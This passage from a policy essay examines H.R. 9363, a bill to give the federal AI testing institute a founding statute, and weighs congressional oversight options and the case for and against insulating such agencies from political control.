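The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032, but later spending laws would have to provide the money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew his amendment because nobody yet knew how much the work would cost. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the limit on expert hires.

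The bill would give the institute only a little insulation.

| Protection | What H.R. 9363 provides |
|---|---|
| Founding statute | Yes, but it expires after five years |
| Separate funding | None |
| Fixed term for the director | None, and no limit on dismissal |
| Duty to publish | None; the director "may" publish evaluations |
| Superiors who must agree | None; the Commerce Department appoints the director alone |
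| Other independent testers | None |

The bill would have done little to prevent the events of 2026. The department could still have dropped Collin Burns after four days. It would have had three months to appoint the first director but no deadline for replacing one who left. The publication clause is a modest improvement because it gives publication decisions to the director rather than the White House, but a director who defied an order could be fired the same day. Formally moving the institute to the White House would require a new law, though an official could still ask its staff to report there informally.

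The bill would make it harder to sideline the institute, as officials reportedly did that summer. The White House would have to include the director in its interagency discussions of AI policy, and she could send findings directly to the National Security Council. The department would also have to report to Congress each year on the institute's budget, goals and staffing, and on new AI capabilities that could affect national security. These provisions would help officials and legislators more than the public.

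A confidentiality clause may matter more than any of this. The institute could not publish a company's information without its consent, and no government could use that information to regulate the company's activity. Companies have good reason to want to protect trade secrets. But a test of an unreleased model depends heavily on what the developer provides, so a company could argue that the clause also covers the results. If it did, developers could legally block unfavorable reports and would no longer need a politician to do so.

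A Senate bill with a similar purpose, S. 3952, would also create the institute by law and would require reports and audits by Congress's audit office and an inspector general, according to the unofficial summary in congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Outside audits suit an agency whose work is partly secret because auditors can examine reports that the public never sees.

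H.R. 9363 had not reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). At that time, Obernolte hoped to combine several AI bills for a vote in December. In late November, he still wanted to pass the summer's legislation before the new Congress met on January 3, 2027 (Vedomosti, *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*). Any bill that both chambers have not passed by then expires and must be reintroduced.

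His partnership with Trahan was also under strain. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that in November she outlined a new version of the FRONTIER Act that would let states keep stricter laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by December 1, and she was considering going ahead without him. H.R. 9363 does not affect state law, so it could pass separately. But if its supporters attach it to the larger package, the institute's statute may have to wait until that dispute is settled.

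### Senator Budd's letter and the new Congress

Congress can also pressure the institute's superiors without passing a law. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) publicized the senator's letter against the order to stop publishing on June 30. In the letter, Budd also asked the White House to let the institute work alongside the NSA. He addressed it to two officials and copied at least five others, including three cabinet secretaries and the White House chief of staff, which suggests it was hard to tell who controlled the institute.

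Within a month the institute released its reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Both fit Budd's request, but he may not have influenced them, since officials had their own reasons to publicize weaknesses in Chinese models. A senator's letter has no legal force, and the institute did not follow these reports with one on an American model.

The November elections gave Congress more ways to follow up. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the incoming Democratic majorities at 259 or more seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. From January, Democrats will run the committees that hold hearings and write spending bills.

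Congress could set a minimum budget for the institute, instead of the current maximum, though the president might withhold the money. It could also protect the institute with a rider, such as one barring the administration from spending money to move the institute's staff to the White House.

Hearings would probably be more useful at first, because nobody outside the government knows why the reports stopped. A committee could demand the text of the June order, any draft reports on American models, and records of officials' meetings with developers. The White House may withhold some of these, and a court fight could last for years. But Kratsios and Sean Cairncross hold posts created by law, and the Senate confirmed them both, so they would find it harder to avoid testifying than a personal adviser to the president would.

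Legislators have many subjects to oversee. Lau and colleagues describe promises of oversight covering AI companies, data centers, ties between the White House and industry, and a scandal over the chip maker Nvidia's sales to China. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI panel because it would take work away from their own committees. Legislators could easily overlook a small institute among these priorities. A new bipartisan caucus on AI safety might help keep attention on it, although a caucus cannot issue subpoenas.

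Congress has the least influence over removal. It can't dismiss the institute's acting director, and current law doesn't let it stop the department from dismissing the next one. It can impeach an official, but conviction takes 67 votes in the Senate, so 11 Republicans would have to join every Democrat. Overriding a veto takes the same number in the Senate and about 30 Republican votes in the House. Even an ordinary bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, which would require four Republicans. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan bills but describes their scope and timing as uncertain.

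The new majorities could themselves threaten the institute. Many of their members campaigned against AI companies, and a committee chair who expects damaging results might be as unhappy with a favorable test as some officials are with an unfavorable one. Committees pose less of this risk when they use hearings to demand existing documents than when they press staff to reach particular conclusions.

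### The case against insulation

Insulating agencies from politicians has serious drawbacks even when the politicians behave well. An agency that nobody can easily punish may favor work that interests its staff, neglect what the public needs, and refuse to admit its mistakes. Insulation also doesn't prevent direct capture. The Office of Thrift Supervision was well protected from appropriators but failed because it was too close to the banks.

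Voters also lose some control. In 2012 the Obama administration wanted the FHFA to let Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac forgive part of what struggling homeowners owed, and offered to pay some of the cost. Edward DeMarco, the FHFA's acting director, refused because he thought it might encourage other borrowers to stop paying. Obama won reelection that November, but DeMarco stayed until a Senate-confirmed successor took over in January 2014. DeMarco may have been right about the borrowers, but he decided a major question of housing policy against the wishes of an elected president.

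Political control can correct mistakes, so protecting an agency from it is not always an improvement. Suppose a laboratory produces 100 findings, of which five are wrong. A superior who reviews them privately blocks 10, including three of the wrong ones and seven correct ones. Without that review, the laboratory would publish three more wrong findings and seven more correct ones. This would do more harm than good if publishing a wrong finding is more than seven-thirds as harmful as blocking a correct one. It might be that harmful if a false report of danger could ruin a small company, as Weeks feared in 1953.

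A duty to publish changes the choice, because the superior keeps her power over policy and can publish her objections to the 10 findings instead of blocking them. Under it, Weeks could still have asked the Post Office to stop treating AD-X2 as a fraud and said that he trusted satisfied customers more than chemists. But the bureau's circular would have stayed in print, and voters could have judged his decision. Politicians could still overrule experts, but not secretly. This is the best answer to the democratic objection, since voters can't hold an official responsible for suppressing a report they never knew existed.

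Publicity works only if somebody with influence reads the report, and most technical findings attract little attention. Experts also make political choices when they decide what to test, and a published result can pressure politicians before anyone has checked it. Giving the superior and the company a short time to respond, and printing their comments beside the findings, would help with the last problem. Politicians should also keep control of an agency's priorities and total budget.

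### Measuring and making rules

The objection about voters is weaker for an agency that only measures, since nobody has to obey a test report and other laboratories can repeat the work. The institute could therefore reasonably have a statute, a duty to list its tests and publish most results, and a director with a short fixed term whom the department could dismiss only for a stated reason. It has less need for separate funding because Congress has so far kept its budget steady, and an annual appropriation gives legislators a regular chance to ask what the institute is doing. Supporting other testers would also protect the public if the institute stopped publishing again.

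A body that makes rules can impose heavy burdens on people who never agreed to them, so voters have a stronger claim to control it. Elected officials should be able to replace its leaders, and courts should be able to review its decisions. It still needs protection from quiet pressure. Requiring it to publish its evidence and reasons can provide that protection. Steady funding is more useful to a regulator than to a laboratory, because a regulator may have to sue companies that can outspend it for years. But the money should not depend on a few large companies, and Congress should review it periodically.

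The FRONTIER Act would blur this distinction. The institute would certify auditors, which would give it influence over which companies could operate easily. The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Companies would have much more reason to attack the institute's findings, and politicians would have more reason to want control of its director. A separate office in the Commerce Department could certify the auditors and advise the secretary on emergency orders, while the institute did only testing.
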